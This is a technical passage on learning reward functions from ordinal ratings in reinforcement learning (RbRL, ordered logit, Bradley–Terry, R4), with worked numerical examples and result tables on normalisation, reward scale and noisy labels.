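The standard statistical model for ordered categories is the ordered logit. In the version described in *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a network gives each item a score s, and increasing thresholds t₁, t₂, … divide the scores into classes. The probability that the label is at or below a given class is 1/(1 + exp(−(t − s))), where t is the upper threshold of that class. The probability of the class itself is this value minus the corresponding value for the class below. The model can be pictured as a rater who perceives the score with some random error and reports the class in which the perceived value falls.

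Both models turn a single score into probabilities for ordered classes, and with two classes they have the same form. An ordered logit learns the thresholds between classes along with the network, while RbRL recalculates its boundaries from the counts and the current returns. Afsharrad and colleagues keep the thresholds in order by adding a positive amount to each one to get the next. *Ordinality in Discrete-level Question Difficulty Estimation* (2025) uses an ordered logit to predict how difficult questions are. It starts with thresholds that make all levels equally likely, then trains them with a learning rate 100 times that of the rest of the network.

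The second difference is that an ordered logit can learn from the labels how consistent the raters are, whereas the original RbRL loss relies on a noise parameter set by hand. However, the ordered logit's scores and thresholds can grow without limit. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if every training example's score already lies between the correct thresholds, multiplying all scores and thresholds by the same number above 1 always lowers the loss. They therefore add a penalty on the squared thresholds. In the original RbRL loss, min–max normalisation prevents this growth.

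The two models also treat narrow classes differently. Suppose an ordered logit has three classes with thresholds at −0.2 and 0.2. An item with a score of 0 lies right in the middle class, yet the probabilities are 0.45, 0.10 and 0.45. This could describe people who rarely choose "ok" and tend to come down on one side or the other. The RbRL formula cannot produce such a pattern, because the class that contains the return is always the most probable. (The midpoint claim, incidentally, is true of an ordered logit's inner classes.)

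An ordinary classifier has even more freedom, because nothing ties its output for "good" to its output for "very good". Its network has one output for each class, and a softmax turns the outputs into probabilities. It could fit the ratings well but be of little direct use in reinforcement learning, because it doesn't give a reward. Someone would have to decide the value of each class and how to divide that value among the fifty steps of a clip. In RbRL, the ratings can influence the class probabilities only through the sum of the step rewards, so a model that fits the ratings is also a reward function.

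A drawback of the RbRL formula is that it can only produce unimodal class probabilities, which Yamasaki (2025), in *Approximately Unimodal Likelihood Models for Ordinal Regression*, defines as probabilities that rise to a single peak and then fall. This is because the log-odds of adjacent classes are positive at every boundary below x and negative at every boundary above it. An unconstrained classifier can also produce probabilities with more than one peak.

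Yamasaki's evidence suggests that requiring unimodal probabilities usually does little harm. In five data sets with ordered categories, the estimated share of cases with unimodal probabilities ranged from 71%, in a data set with nine classes, to more than 99.9%, in one with four. If the probabilities were drawn at random, the shares would be 0.1% for nine classes and 33% for four. Yamasaki also reports that in earlier tests on small training sets, models with the restriction could predict better than unrestricted classifiers, which matters for RbRL because labels are scarce.

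The exceptions are cases in which raters use different criteria. Some people may call a robot that slides quickly on its back "very bad" because of its posture, while others call it "good" because of its speed. An unconstrained classifier can put half the probability on each rating. The RbRL formula uses a single return, and the best fit is often near "ok", a rating that nobody gave.

### Does the loss ignore the order of the classes?

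In the multi-task paper, Wu and colleagues object that cross-entropy treats the rating classes as independent and penalises only misclassification, so it doesn't reflect that a rating of 3 is closer to 4 than to 1. They therefore add a regression term.

Cross-entropy loss ignores the order of the ratings when the classifier is free to assign any probability to each class. Suppose a clip has a rating of 3 and the classifier gives that class a probability of 0.2. The loss is 1.61 whether the remaining 0.8 is on class 4 or class 1.

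With the RbRL formula, however, the probabilities cannot change independently. The boundaries put the classes in order, so a large mistake gives a larger loss than a small one. Take five evenly spaced classes, numbered 0 to 4, with k = 30, and again a clip rated 3. The loss is 1.47 if the reward model puts the clip in the middle of class 4, and 5.28 if it puts the clip in the middle of class 1. The correction to the clip's return is also 2.6 times as strong in the second case, because it is proportional to the gap between the midpoint of the class the rater chose and the average midpoint M.

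Part of the objection still holds, because the formula measures mistakes in units of normalised return and not in rating steps. If most clips are "very bad", the lowest class may stretch from 0 to 0.8. If the other four classes divide the remaining range equally, a clip in the middle of class 1 with a rating of 3 has a loss of 1.61, about the same as a blind guess among five classes, even though the rating is off by two classes. A low k has a similar effect. With k = 1 and even spacing, the two losses of 1.47 and 5.28 become 1.44 and 1.66. The objection is therefore much stronger against the formula as Luu and colleagues print it than against the version with k = 30.

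### How other clips affect a rating

Calculating the probability of each class for a clip depends on other rated clips, because R_min, R_max and every inner boundary come from them. White and colleagues say they model these probabilities without comparing the clip to other clips. That is true only of the person, who sees one clip at a time, and of the formula once the boundaries are known.

Suppose the person rates a seventh clip as "good" and its predicted return is 22. The range of returns doubles from 10 to 20, so the clip that was at 0.4 moves to 0.2. The boundaries become 0.175 and 0.425. The clip still falls under "ok", but the probability of that class drops from 0.78 to 0.58, although neither the clip's rating nor its predicted return has changed. The log-odds are a product of two distances, so when a new extreme clip halves all the distances, the log-odds shrink to a quarter. One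 outlying return can therefore bring the class probabilities of every other clip closer together.

In practice the comparison set is often smaller still. White and colleagues define the normalisation over all rated clips but minimise the loss on batches. Luu and colleagues normalise within the current training batch, and *RbRL2.0* (Wu, White and colleagues, 2025) also describes normalising across a batch. The same clip can then have a different x, and be compared with different boundaries, each time it appears in a batch.

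A batch may also lack a class altogether. White and colleagues give an empty class a width of zero by setting its upper edge equal to its lower one. Take a batch with only the four lowest of the original six clips, three rated "bad" and one "ok". The "ok" clip now has the highest return, so its x is 1, and the empty class "good" has both its edges there as well. The formula gives "ok" and "good" a probability of 0.49 each, even though no clip in the batch has a "good" rating. (Luu and colleagues report that batches with a single class disrupt the choice of boundaries and make training unstable.)

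This dependence on other clips limits how much of a rating's absolute meaning the reward model can learn. Suppose one person rates the three lowest of the six clips "bad" and the other three "ok", while a second person rates the same two groups "ok" and "good". The second person thinks more highly of the robot, but both sets of ratings divide the clips at x = 0.35 and train the reward model to produce the same order. They differ only at the ends of the scale, where the empty class takes probability from "ok" for the best clip in the first case and for the worst clip in the second. The loss can use the difference between "both are bad" and "both are good" only when the data set also contains clips from other classes.

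## Turning the model's output into a reward for the policy

The original RbRL loss computes a predicted return, a normalised return and a set of class probabilities for each clip. The policy needs one reward per step, and published descriptions differ on which of these quantities supplies it. In the related-work section of the multi-task paper, Wu and colleagues write that RbRL trains a classifier and uses its normalised class scores as rewards. In their method section, they instead normalise the clip's return, and only inside the loss.

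The method section matches the original algorithm. White and colleagues define the learned quantity as the step reward r̂(s, a), use min–max normalisation and class probabilities only to fit it, and give no separate formula for scaling it before the policy uses it. Their settings for simulated raters come from B-Pref, a 2021 benchmark for preference-based methods, and their settings for human raters come from the 2017 method. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* lists their algorithm among those that, like PEBBLE, recompute all stored rewards after each update. The stored experience consists of single steps and a class probability applies to a whole clip, so the recomputed number must be the step reward.

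### Step rewards and expected classes

One could still build a reward from class probabilities. Suppose an ordinary classifier gives a clip probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 for classes 0 ("bad"), 1 ("ok") and 2 ("good"). The expected class is

0 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.2.

A clip with probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 has an expected class of 0.8. The most likely class is "ok" for both clips, so a reward equal to the most likely class would be the same for both.

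The expected class depends on the numbers assigned to the classes. Suppose the classes are numbered 0, 1 and 2, and a clip that divides opinion has probabilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, while one that most people would call "ok" has probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. Both have an expected class of 1. Changing the number for "good" from 2 to 3 gives the divisive clip the higher score, 1.4 against 1.1, but changing it to 1.5 gives that clip the lower score, 0.80 against 0.95. A programmer has to choose these numbers because the ratings give only the order of the classes. The programmer also has to divide the score among the clip's steps. For example, a score of 1.2 for a 50-step clip could become a reward of 1.2/50 = 0.024 at each step.

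The step-reward route needs neither decision. The table compares the two routes on the six clips from the previous section, using the RbRL class probabilities with k = 30.

| Predicted return | Most likely class | Expected class |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.22 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.78 |
| 9 | 1 | 1.05 |
| 12 | 2 | 1.95 |

With step rewards, a policy gains 1 by improving its return from 2 to 3, and 3 by improving it from 6 to 9. With expected classes, it gains almost nothing by improving from 2 to 3. Improving from 5 to 6 crosses a class boundary, so the policy gains 0.56, twice as much as it gains by improving from 6 to 9. Expected classes also cannot exceed 2, so behaviour better than any rated clip gets hardly any extra reward. Step rewards have no such limit, so the policy can keep improving, but it can also exploit errors in the reward model.

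Expected ratings do appear in the analysis of a different loss. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* fits the rank of each clip's predicted return to the clip's rating, and shows that when raters make random errors, the loss is lowest if the rank equals the average rating the clip would receive. Minimizing the loss therefore still orders the clips correctly, unless the errors give a worse clip a higher average rating than a better one. The policy still receives step rewards in this method.

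### Two ways to rescale the same rewards

Suppose a reward model gives three steps rewards of 2, 4 and 9. Standardisation subtracts the mean, 5, from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation, 2.94. Min–max normalisation uses the same formula as in the RbRL loss, here with a range of 7.

| Predicted reward | Standardised | Min–max |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1.02 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.34 | 0.29 |
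| 9 | 1.36 | 1 |

Standardisation and min–max scaling both keep the order and leave the upper gap 2.5 times as large as the lower one, but they differ in where they put zero and in the size of the unit. Christiano and colleagues standardise the rewards that the policy receives. The min–max step in the original RbRL loss applies to the returns of whole clips and affects the policy only through the fitted reward model.

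If every episode lasts 100 steps, adding 5 to each reward adds 500 to every policy's return, so the best policy stays the same. But adding a constant can change which policy is best when the agent's behaviour can end the episode. For example, a robot might earn 2 for each step spent falling and 4 for each step spent stumbling forward. It can fall over in 10 steps, which ends the episode, or stumble on for all 100. With standardised rewards and no discounting, falling gives 10 × (−1.02) = −10.2 and stumbling gives 100 × (−0.34) = −34, so the robot does better by falling over at once. With min–max rewards, falling gives 0 and stumbling gives 28.6, so it does better by staying up.

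Min–max normalisation fails in the opposite case, when an episode ends in success. Suppose a robot earns 4 for each step of walking around a room and 9 for the step through the door, which ends the episode. Walking around for 100 steps again earns 28.6 with min–max rewards. Leaving on the tenth step earns only 9 × 0.29 + 1 = 3.6, so the robot stays in the room. With standardised rewards, leaving is the better choice because it gives −1.7, compared with −34 for staying.

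Christiano and colleagues avoided both problems by removing variable-length episodes. In the robotics tasks, they replaced the rule that ends an episode after a fall with a penalty that the agent had to learn about. In the Atari games, they hid lost lives and the ends of games from the agent, so it experienced one continuous episode. They explained that termination rules reveal information about the task. If all rewards are positive and a fall ends the episode, a robot can learn to stay upright even if no rater has judged a fall.

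Language models usually receive one reward for a whole answer, so a constant added to every reward does not accumulate over steps. A simple training method in Lambert's course slides subtracts the batch's average reward before updating the model, which removes any such constant. Rewards of 2, 4 and 9 become −3, −1 and 4, as do rewards of 102, 104 and 109.

### When the size of the reward matters

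If the policy maximises only the sum of the rewards, multiplying them all by 10 does not change which policy is best. Most algorithms, however, add other terms to the objective. SAC and the algorithms in the 2017 paper include an entropy bonus, which encourages exploration by rewarding the agent for varying its choices.

The formula for the best policy under a similar penalty shows the effect of scale. Developers often train language models with a penalty, weighted by a number β, for moving away from a reference model. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, proves that the best policy then chooses an answer y with probability proportional to

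π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β),

where π_ref(y) is the reference model's probability for that answer and r(y) is its reward. Adding a constant to every reward multiplies all these terms by the same factor, which cancels when they are scaled to sum to 1. Doubling the rewards has the same effect as halving β.

If the reference gives all options the same probability, the penalty works as an entropy bonus. Suppose an agent with β = 0.5 chooses once between the actions with rewards 4 and 9 in the table. It picks the better action 81% of the time with the min–max rewards, which differ by 0.71, and 97% of the time with the standardised rewards, which differ by 1.70. Some versions of SAC adjust the weight of the bonus to keep the policy's randomness near a target, which largely cancels the effect of rescaling the rewards.

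Christiano and colleagues scaled the rewards to a standard deviation of 1 in the robotics tasks and 0.05 in the Atari games. They note that for Atari they could equally have changed the learning rate and the entropy bonus, but the smaller rewards let them keep the settings used with the games' real scores. The entropy bonus had a weight of 0.01 in both robotics and Atari, except for one robot, where it was 0.001. Relative to the standard deviation of the reward, a weight of 0.01 was twenty times as large in Atari as in robotics.

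A hand-written penalty has a fixed size, so rescaling the learned reward can change which behaviour gets the most reward overall. Raters can't see how much force a robot's motors apply, so a designer might subtract 0.5 from the reward for every step with excessive force. If such force raises the learned reward for a step from 0.29 to 1, the gain of 0.71 exceeds the penalty. If the designer halves the learned rewards, the gain falls to about 0.36, and the robot gets more reward by avoiding excessive force.

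Clipping replaces any value outside a fixed range with the nearest limit, so its effect depends on the rewards' zero point and scale. If the limits are −1 and 1, the original rewards 2, 4 and 9 all become 1, and the policy receives the same reward for all three. If the rewards are standardised first, clipping gives −1, −0.34 and 1, and if they are min–max scaled first, it changes nothing. Standard Atari training clips real rewards in this way. Christiano and colleagues consider clipping unsuitable for continuous control, where the relative sizes of the rewards matter for learning.

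### What the labels leave open

How freely the programmer can choose a scale depends on the loss. Suppose a new reward model gives a × r̂ + c at every step, where a is positive. The return of an H-step clip then changes from R to aR + cH.

The Bradley–Terry model uses the difference between two returns, which becomes

a(R_A − R_B) + c(H_A − H_B).

If the clips have equal length, the added constant c cancels, but the scale factor a still affects the predicted preference. A difference of 1 in total reward gives the better clip a 73% chance of being preferred, and tripling the rewards raises this to 95%, which changes the loss. Comparisons between equal-length clips therefore determine the reward up to an added constant, provided the clips vary enough to separate the contributions of individual steps.

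The scale of the rewards depends on how consistently people choose, because the model estimates the strength of a preference from that consistency. If two people have the same tastes, the one who answers more carefully gets a reward model with larger differences between rewards. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), a paper on personalising models from pairwise choices, separates the weights a person gives to different rewards from a temperature, which measures how random the choices are. Multiplying both by the same number leaves every choice probability unchanged, so the paper fixes the scale by making the weights sum to 1. The usual Bradley–Terry loss for reward models instead sets the temperature to 1.

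*ResponseRank* (2025) notes that when a separate score is estimated for each item, comparisons fix the scores up to a single constant only if a chain of preferences leads from any item to any other. If a data set compares poems only with poems and program code only with code, each group has its own zero point. The same could happen in a control task if both clips in each pair always come from the same stage of training. The reward model would then have to infer how early clips compare with late ones from the states and actions they share.

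In the original RbRL loss, both a and c disappear. The normalised return of a clip becomes

x = ((aR + cH) − (aR_min + cH)) / ((aR_max + cH) − (aR_min + cH)) = (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min),

which is the old value. The inner class boundaries are averages of such values, so they stay where they were, and so do the class probabilities and the loss. (Discounting replaces H with a sum of powers of γ, which is still the same for all clips of equal length.)

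If each of the six clips has 50 steps and there is no discounting, tripling every step reward and then subtracting 1 changes the returns from 2, 3, 5, 6, 9 and 12 to −44, −41, −35, −32, −23 and −14. The loss is still 0.60, although the only clip that the person called "good" now has a return of −14. Even though the person gave absolute ratings, "good" has no fixed numerical value in the reward model and need not correspond to a positive return.

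| Loss | Add a constant to every step | Multiply every reward by a positive number |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, equal lengths | no change | changes |
| Bradley–Terry, unequal lengths | changes | changes |
| Original RbRL, equal lengths | no change | no change |
| Original RbRL, unequal lengths | changes | no change |

The human study in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* included clips of unequal length. In the Hopper task, clips had at most 200 steps, and the shorter ones often showed failures because a fall ended the episode. A model that gave every step a reward of 1 would rank these clips by length and get much of the order right. Such clips carry information about the zero point, but also make it easy for a model to reward mere survival.

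A designer could recover some of the absolute meaning of the ratings after training. In the six-clip example, the boundary between "bad" and "ok" lies at x = 0.35, which corresponds to a return of 5.5. Subtracting 5.5/50 = 0.11 from every step reward gives the "bad" clips negative returns and all the others positive ones. In a task where the agent can end the episode early, continuing would then add to its return whenever the behaviour was at least "ok". White and colleagues do not describe this adjustment. Alternatively, training the predicted return towards a numerical target for each rating, as the multi-task paper does, fixes both the zero point and the unit.

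### Ensembles and outliers

The reward models in an ensemble need a common scale before their outputs are averaged. Suppose one model gives three steps rewards of 2, 4 and 9, while another gives them 90, 40 and 20. The plain averages are 46, 22 and 14.5, so the order follows the second model because its numbers are larger. Christiano and colleagues normalise each model's output separately before averaging. Standardisation gives −1.02, −0.34 and 1.36 for the first model and 1.36, −0.34 and −1.02 for the second, and the averages are 0.17, −0.34 and 0.17. The models now count equally, and the averaged rewards differ little because the two models rank the steps in opposite orders.

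This matters more for the original RbRL loss than for the Bradley–Terry loss, because two RbRL models can fit the ratings equally well with rewards of very different sizes. PEBBLE limits the problem by passing each model's output through a tanh function, which keeps every reward between −1 and 1, but one model can still use the whole range while another uses a tenth of it. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* averages the raw outputs of its models, but also penalizes the square of the predicted rewards during training, which discourages large values.

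An extreme reward can compress the differences between ordinary rewards more under min–max normalisation than under standardisation. If a reward of 100 is added to 99 rewards, 33 each of 2, 4 and 9, the range grows from 7 to 98, and min–max normalisation shrinks the gap between 2 and 4 from 0.29 to 0.02. The standard deviation grows from 2.94 to 9.90, and the standardised gap shrinks from 0.68 to 0.20. Standardisation becomes less sensitive to the outlier as the number of ordinary rewards grows, whereas min–max normalisation depends only on the smallest and largest rewards.

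Developers can also limit outlying rewards while fitting the reward model. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (2025) adds a term to the Bradley–Terry loss that pushes the rewards in each batch to sum to zero. This sets a zero point for the rewards, which the comparisons leave undetermined. The term's main purpose is to penalise abnormally large rewards. The paper links these to excessive variation in the length of the network's internal vectors, and links that variation to policies that exploit the reward model's errors.

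### Rewards that change during training

The reward model changes while the policy learns from it. White and colleagues refitted theirs every 20,000 steps in one simulated task and every 30,000 in another. A refit should correct the order of the clips, but it can also shift the rewards' zero point or change their scale, and the original RbRL loss doesn't constrain either.

The reward scale can grow under plain gradient descent. If the network's last layer is linear, multiplying its weights by a positive number leaves the RbRL loss unchanged. Each gradient step on these weights is therefore perpendicular to the weight vector and makes it longer. A tanh output or a penalty on large rewards limits this growth.

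Relabelling the stored experience, as PEBBLE does, puts the rewards for all the old steps on the new scale, but it does not immediately correct the critic, the part of SAC that estimates future reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, adding 0.5 to the reward at every step raises the long-run total by 0.5/(1 − 0.99) = 50. The critic has to learn this difference even though the best behaviour hasn't changed.

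Standardising the rewards again after each refit keeps their mean and spread constant, but each step's standardised reward depends on which steps the program uses to compute the mean and standard deviation. If it uses recent behaviour, the rewards may be 2, 4 and 9 at first and 4, 9 and 14 after the policy has improved. A step that the reward model scores at 9 both times then falls from a standardised reward of 1.36 to 0. This shift in the zero point does not affect which policy is best when episodes have a fixed length, but when they can end early, it can make stopping more rewarding than continuing. Computing the mean and standard deviation on a fixed set of clips avoids the shift caused by changes in the policy's behaviour.

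Christiano and colleagues took two further precautions against a changing reward. For the robotics tasks, they adjusted the entropy bonus, because a policy that has settled on one behaviour may explore too little when the reward changes. For Atari, they trained the reward model for 200 passes over the first comparisons before the policy began to learn. An untrained reward model gives essentially arbitrary rewards, and they wanted to reduce the risk of the policy learning bad behaviour from these rewards and being unable to unlearn it.

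## Weaknesses of the rating loss and proposed repairs

The worked example had three clips rated "bad", two "ok" and one "good". Ratings from a real training run are usually spread much less evenly, and some are wrong. Five papers from 2025 and 2026 test changes to the original RbRL method, mostly with simulated raters or a vision-language model instead of people.

### Batches with a single class

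White and colleagues name class imbalance as a limitation of their method. They say longer training may not help the reward model, because the collected ratings can become very unbalanced. Luu and colleagues ran into the same problem while developing ERL-VLM, in which a vision-language model rates the agent's behaviour. Early in training, most ratings were "bad", many batches contained only one class, and the reward model predicted "bad" for nearly everything.

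The rating loss can train the model to separate clips that have the same rating. Suppose every clip in a batch is rated "bad" on the three-class scale. The "bad" class then runs from 0 to 1, while "ok" and "good" are empty, with both their edges at 1. The formula gives log-odds of k(1 − x) for "bad" against either of the other classes, so the clip with the highest predicted return gets a probability of one third for each class. The loss for each other clip falls as its predicted return drops further below the highest. Training on this batch therefore widens the gap between the top clip and the rest, even though equal ratings give no information about order. Early in training, the top clip may rank highest only because of the network's random starting weights.

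ERL-VLM uses stratified sampling, which puts clips from every class into each batch, and weights the loss by class frequency. If a data set has 90 "bad" clips, 8 "average" and 2 "good", weights inversely proportional to frequency make an error on a "good" clip count 45 times as much as an error on a "bad" one. But the model then trains repeatedly on the same two "good" clips, so a mistake in either rating does more damage.

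Stratified sampling also cannot supply a class that the rater has not used yet. Luu and colleagues train on batches of 512, and a random batch would miss a class that makes up 2% of the data only about once in 30,000 batches. Single-class batches should therefore be common only while almost all the ratings in the data set are "bad". Much of the benefit of stratified sampling may come from giving rare classes more influence later on.

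### Wrong ratings

Vision-language models make mistakes when they rate, and cross-entropy puts heavy weight on a rating to which the reward model assigns a very low probability. ERL-VLM replaces cross-entropy with the absolute error, summed over the rating classes. If the reward model assigns probability p to the chosen class, the error on that class is 1 − p. The other classes each have a target of 0, but their probabilities add up to 1 − p, so the total error is 2(1 − p).

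| Probability of the chosen class | Cross-entropy | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| 0.10 | 2.30 | 1.80 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 1.98 |
| 0.0001 | 9.21 | 2.00 |

The absolute error never exceeds 2. It changes a clip's return by 2p times as much as cross-entropy does, where p is the probability the model assigns to the rating the clip received. A rating with a probability near zero therefore has almost no effect.

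Absolute error also guarantees that one kind of rating noise leaves the best reward model unchanged. For any clip, the absolute errors for all n possible ratings add up to 2(n − 1), whatever the model predicts. Suppose a rater using three classes is wrong 20% of the time and picks the two wrong classes equally often. The expected loss is then 0.7 times the loss with correct ratings, plus 0.4. The same reward model minimizes both losses, which is not guaranteed with cross-entropy.

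Real errors are unlikely to be this regular. Luu and colleagues had Gemini-1.5-Pro rate successful demonstrations ten times and checked its "bad" and "good" ratings against whether the task was complete. It was right 90% of the time in Sweep Into, 65% in Drawer Open and 67% in Soccer. In each repeat, about a third of these ratings were wrong in Drawer Open and Soccer, although Luu and colleagues take the small variation between repeats as a sign that the inconsistencies are minor.

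When k is high, the absolute error can prevent the reward model from learning from a correct rating. Suppose a rater calls the best of the six clips "bad". With k = 30, the cross-entropy loss for that clip is 19.6, while the absolute error is 2 and barely corrects the model. This helps if the rating is wrong, but not if the rating is right and the model is wrong, as it often is early in training. With k = 1, as in the formula Luu and colleagues publish, the model gives the clip a 21% chance of being "bad". The absolute error can then still correct the model, but the cross-entropy loss is only 1.54, so there is little need to limit it.

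Their ablation, which removed parts of the method to see how much each contributes, used the same three tasks. Replacing cross-entropy with the absolute error brought the largest improvement over the original method. Stratified sampling and weighting helped mainly in Sweep Into and Drawer Open, but the test removed both together, so it cannot separate their effects. The results are learning curves from three runs per version, so the ranking of the changes is less certain than the finding that the full method beat the original. Cross-entropy reacts weakly to errors at k = 1, so the formula alone does not explain why the absolute error helped so much.

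Label smoothing, a common alternative, did not help in Drawer Open. It keeps cross-entropy but lowers the chosen class's target from 1 to 0.93 and gives each of the other two classes 0.03. Luu and colleagues varied the number of classes in two tasks, and using four hurt performance in both. Two classes worked best in Sweep Into, where the puck is either in the hole or not, and three worked best in Drawer Open, where the drawer can be partly open.

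### Sensitivity to settings

In *Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Rose, White and colleagues (2025) varied eight aspects of the original method using simulated raters. They describe the paper as work in progress. The table gives some of their results for the noise parameter k, as average episode reward with the reported spread.

| k | Walker, 6 classes | Quadruped, 6 classes | Cheetah, 2 classes |
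|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 916 ± 3 | 370 ± 114 | 372 ± 6 |
| 1 | 931 ± 9 | 478 ± 138 | 481 ± 13 |
| 5 | 914 ± 5 | 474 ± 138 | 455 ± 27 |
| 10 | 912 ± 1 | 381 ± 192 | 427 ± 75 |

Setting k = 1 did best in four of the six combinations of task and number of classes, and Rose and colleagues recommend a value near 1. They tested nothing above 10, so the results don't show how k = 30, which other papers use, would compare.

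Training works with k = 1, even though the class probabilities are then nearly equal, because a low k still raises the return of highly rated clips and lowers that of poorly rated ones. It mainly makes the gradients smaller, and Adam, the optimiser in the original code, largely compensates by scaling its steps to the gradients' recent size. A low k also limits how far a single wrong rating can distort the reward.

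Rose and colleagues also tried dropout, which switches off a random share of the network's units at each training step to reduce overfitting. In Walker with six classes, the reward rose from 673 ± 83 without dropout to 850 ± 19 at a rate of 5%, fell to 627 ± 43 at 10%, and rose again to 814 ± 28 at 25%. With three runs per rate, much of this variation could be chance. In Cheetah with two classes, every dropout rate gave a lower average reward (466 to 550) than no dropout (584).

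Changing the network's activation function from tanh to arctan raised the reward in Cheetah with two classes from 130 to almost 300. But the reward for the same task, also with two classes, was 481 in the experiments on k and 584 in those on dropout. Some other difference between the sets of experiments evidently affected the reward more than the activation function did, so only results from the same set are comparable.

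The experiments on "reward boundaries" varied the simulated rater's strictness, not the class boundaries in the loss. The rater divided an assumed maximum return into equal parts, one for each class. With two classes, it would rate a Cheetah clip with a return of 11 "good" if the maximum were 20, but "bad" if it were 25. Over five runs, the original formula did best with a maximum of 25 for two classes and 20 for six. Human raters also differ in strictness, but an experimenter cannot set how strict they are.

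Rose and colleagues combined the settings that had done best overall: k = 1, arctan, 5% dropout, two hidden layers, a higher learning rate and a newer version of Adam. Over ten runs in Walker, the combination matched or beat the original and varied less. They chose the settings on the same tasks as this test, which favours the tuned version.

### The midpoint formula

One of the eight changes concerns the loss itself. Rose and colleagues replace the product of the distances to a class's two edges with the squared distance to its midpoint m_i:

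P(i) = exp(−k (x − m_i)²) / (the same expression summed over all n classes).

The two formulas are closely related. If w_i is the width of class i, then

(x − b_i)(x − b_{i+1}) = (x − m_i)² − w_i²/4.

The original formula is thus the midpoint formula with an extra factor of exp(k w_i²/4), which is larger for wider classes. If all classes are equally wide, the factor cancels and the formulas are identical.

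When the classes have unequal widths, dropping the factor moves the point where two neighbouring classes are equally probable from the boundary between them to halfway between their midpoints. In the six-clip example, the boundaries are 0.35 and 0.85 and the midpoints are 0.175, 0.6 and 0.925, so these points move to 0.3875 and 0.7625. Each clip's own class is still its most probable one, but the probability of "ok" for the clip at 0.4 falls from 0.78 to 0.58.

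Class imbalance makes the shift larger. If "bad" covers returns from 0 to 0.8 and the other two classes split the rest equally, the lower dividing line is at 0.625. The formula then makes "ok" the most probable class for a clip with a return of 0.7, which is well inside the range of "bad". The boundary rule is meant to give each class as many clips as the person put in it, and the midpoint formula partly undoes this.

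The rewards show no clear winner. At k = 1, the midpoint formula scored 912 ± 19 in Walker, 560 ± 192 in Quadruped and 479 ± 84 in Cheetah, with the same class numbers as in the table.

### Turning ratings into numerical targets

The regression term that Wu and colleagues add in the multi-task paper is the squared difference between a clip's predicted return and a numerical target for its rating. The target is

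log(1 + α × (the rating summed over the clip's steps)),

with α = 0.5. For a clip of 50 steps, the targets are as follows.

| Rating | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0 | 3.26 | 3.93 | 4.33 | 4.62 | 4.84 |

The logarithm compresses high ratings, which Wu and colleagues want for stability because most early clips have low ratings. It also makes the step from 0 to 1 almost five times as large as the step from 1 to 2. This spacing comes from the logarithm, α and clip length rather than from the rater, so the regression term adds numerical information that the ratings do not contain. The term also pulls all clips in a class towards one return, which erases the differences between them.

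The full loss weights the two terms with learned parameters λ_c and λ_r:

L_c / (2λ_c²) + log λ_c + L_r / (2λ_r²) + log λ_r,

where L_c is the cross-entropy loss and L_r the regression loss. For a given loss L, the best λ² equals L, which makes the weight 1/(2L). If L_c is 0.5 and L_r is 2, the weights are 1 and 0.25. An advantage of this scheme is that the balance does not depend on the units of the targets. Doubling all returns and targets makes L_r four times as large and its weight a quarter as large. Wu and colleagues describe the weights as the model's confidence in each term, but a term can have a small loss simply because it is easy to fit, and that doesn't make it a better account of how people rate.

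Wu and colleagues tested the method on six simulated control tasks, using rating scales of two to six classes. They ran each configuration ten times with 2,000 simulated ratings, all gathered early in training. They report that the method consistently beat the original RbRL loss. In a few Cartpole and Walker configurations with two or four classes, fixed equal weights or regression alone did slightly better than the learned weights. With the right number of classes, the method also beat PPO trained on the true reward in every task. That comparison favors their method, because they chose the best of five class numbers after the fact and compared its result with a single PPO result.

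Simulated ratings may also suit regression better than human ratings do. The simulated rater divides the true return into ranges, so a higher rating always means a higher true return, which is also the experiment's measure of success. The tests cannot show whether people's ratings fit the logarithm.

### Ranking one clip from each class

The original RbRL loss keeps changing the predicted returns of clips within each rating class even when all the clips are already in the right order. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* proposes a method called R4 (Ranked Return Regression for RL), whose loss depends only on the order.

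R4 draws one clip from each class, ranks the clips by predicted return starting from 0, and compares each rank with the clip's rating. The loss is the average squared difference. Suppose three clips have ratings of 1, 2 and 0, and their predicted ranks are 0, 2 and 1. The loss is

((0 − 1)² + (2 − 2)² + (1 − 0)²) / 3 = 2/3.

The six clips allow 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 draws, and all have a loss of 0. If the person had swapped the ratings of the clips with returns of 5 and 6, the one draw containing both would have a loss of 2/3, and the average over the six draws would be 0.11. R4 makes 64 draws for each update. Rare classes appear in every draw, so class imbalance does not distort the loss, but a class with a single clip depends entirely on that clip's rating.

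Ordinary ranks jump from one whole number to the next, so they have no useful gradient. R4 therefore uses soft ranks, which change gradually when two returns are close. The experiments use a smoothing strength of 1, which gives returns of 5, 5.4 and 12 soft ranks of 0.3, 0.7 and 2. If the ratings are 0, 1 and 2, the loss is 0.06, and it falls to 0 once the lower two returns are 1 apart.

Beyond that distance, the soft ranks equal the ordinary ones and stop responding to small changes. This is harmless if the order is right, but if two clips are far apart in the wrong order, the loss is large and has no gradient to correct them. Predicted returns must therefore stay fairly close together early in training, and R4's penalty on large rewards helps keep them there. R4 doesn't need the original loss's class boundaries or k, but it adds a setting of its own, the smoothing strength. In one task,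 83% of runs with strengths between 0.065 and 1 learned a successful policy.

### What the theorem for R4 proves

The paper proves that the R4 loss is "complete and minimal" under three assumptions. The first is that the person has a fixed reward function and rates without noise, so that each class covers its own range of true returns. The second is that the network can represent this reward function, and the third is that the ranking operator returns exact ranks.

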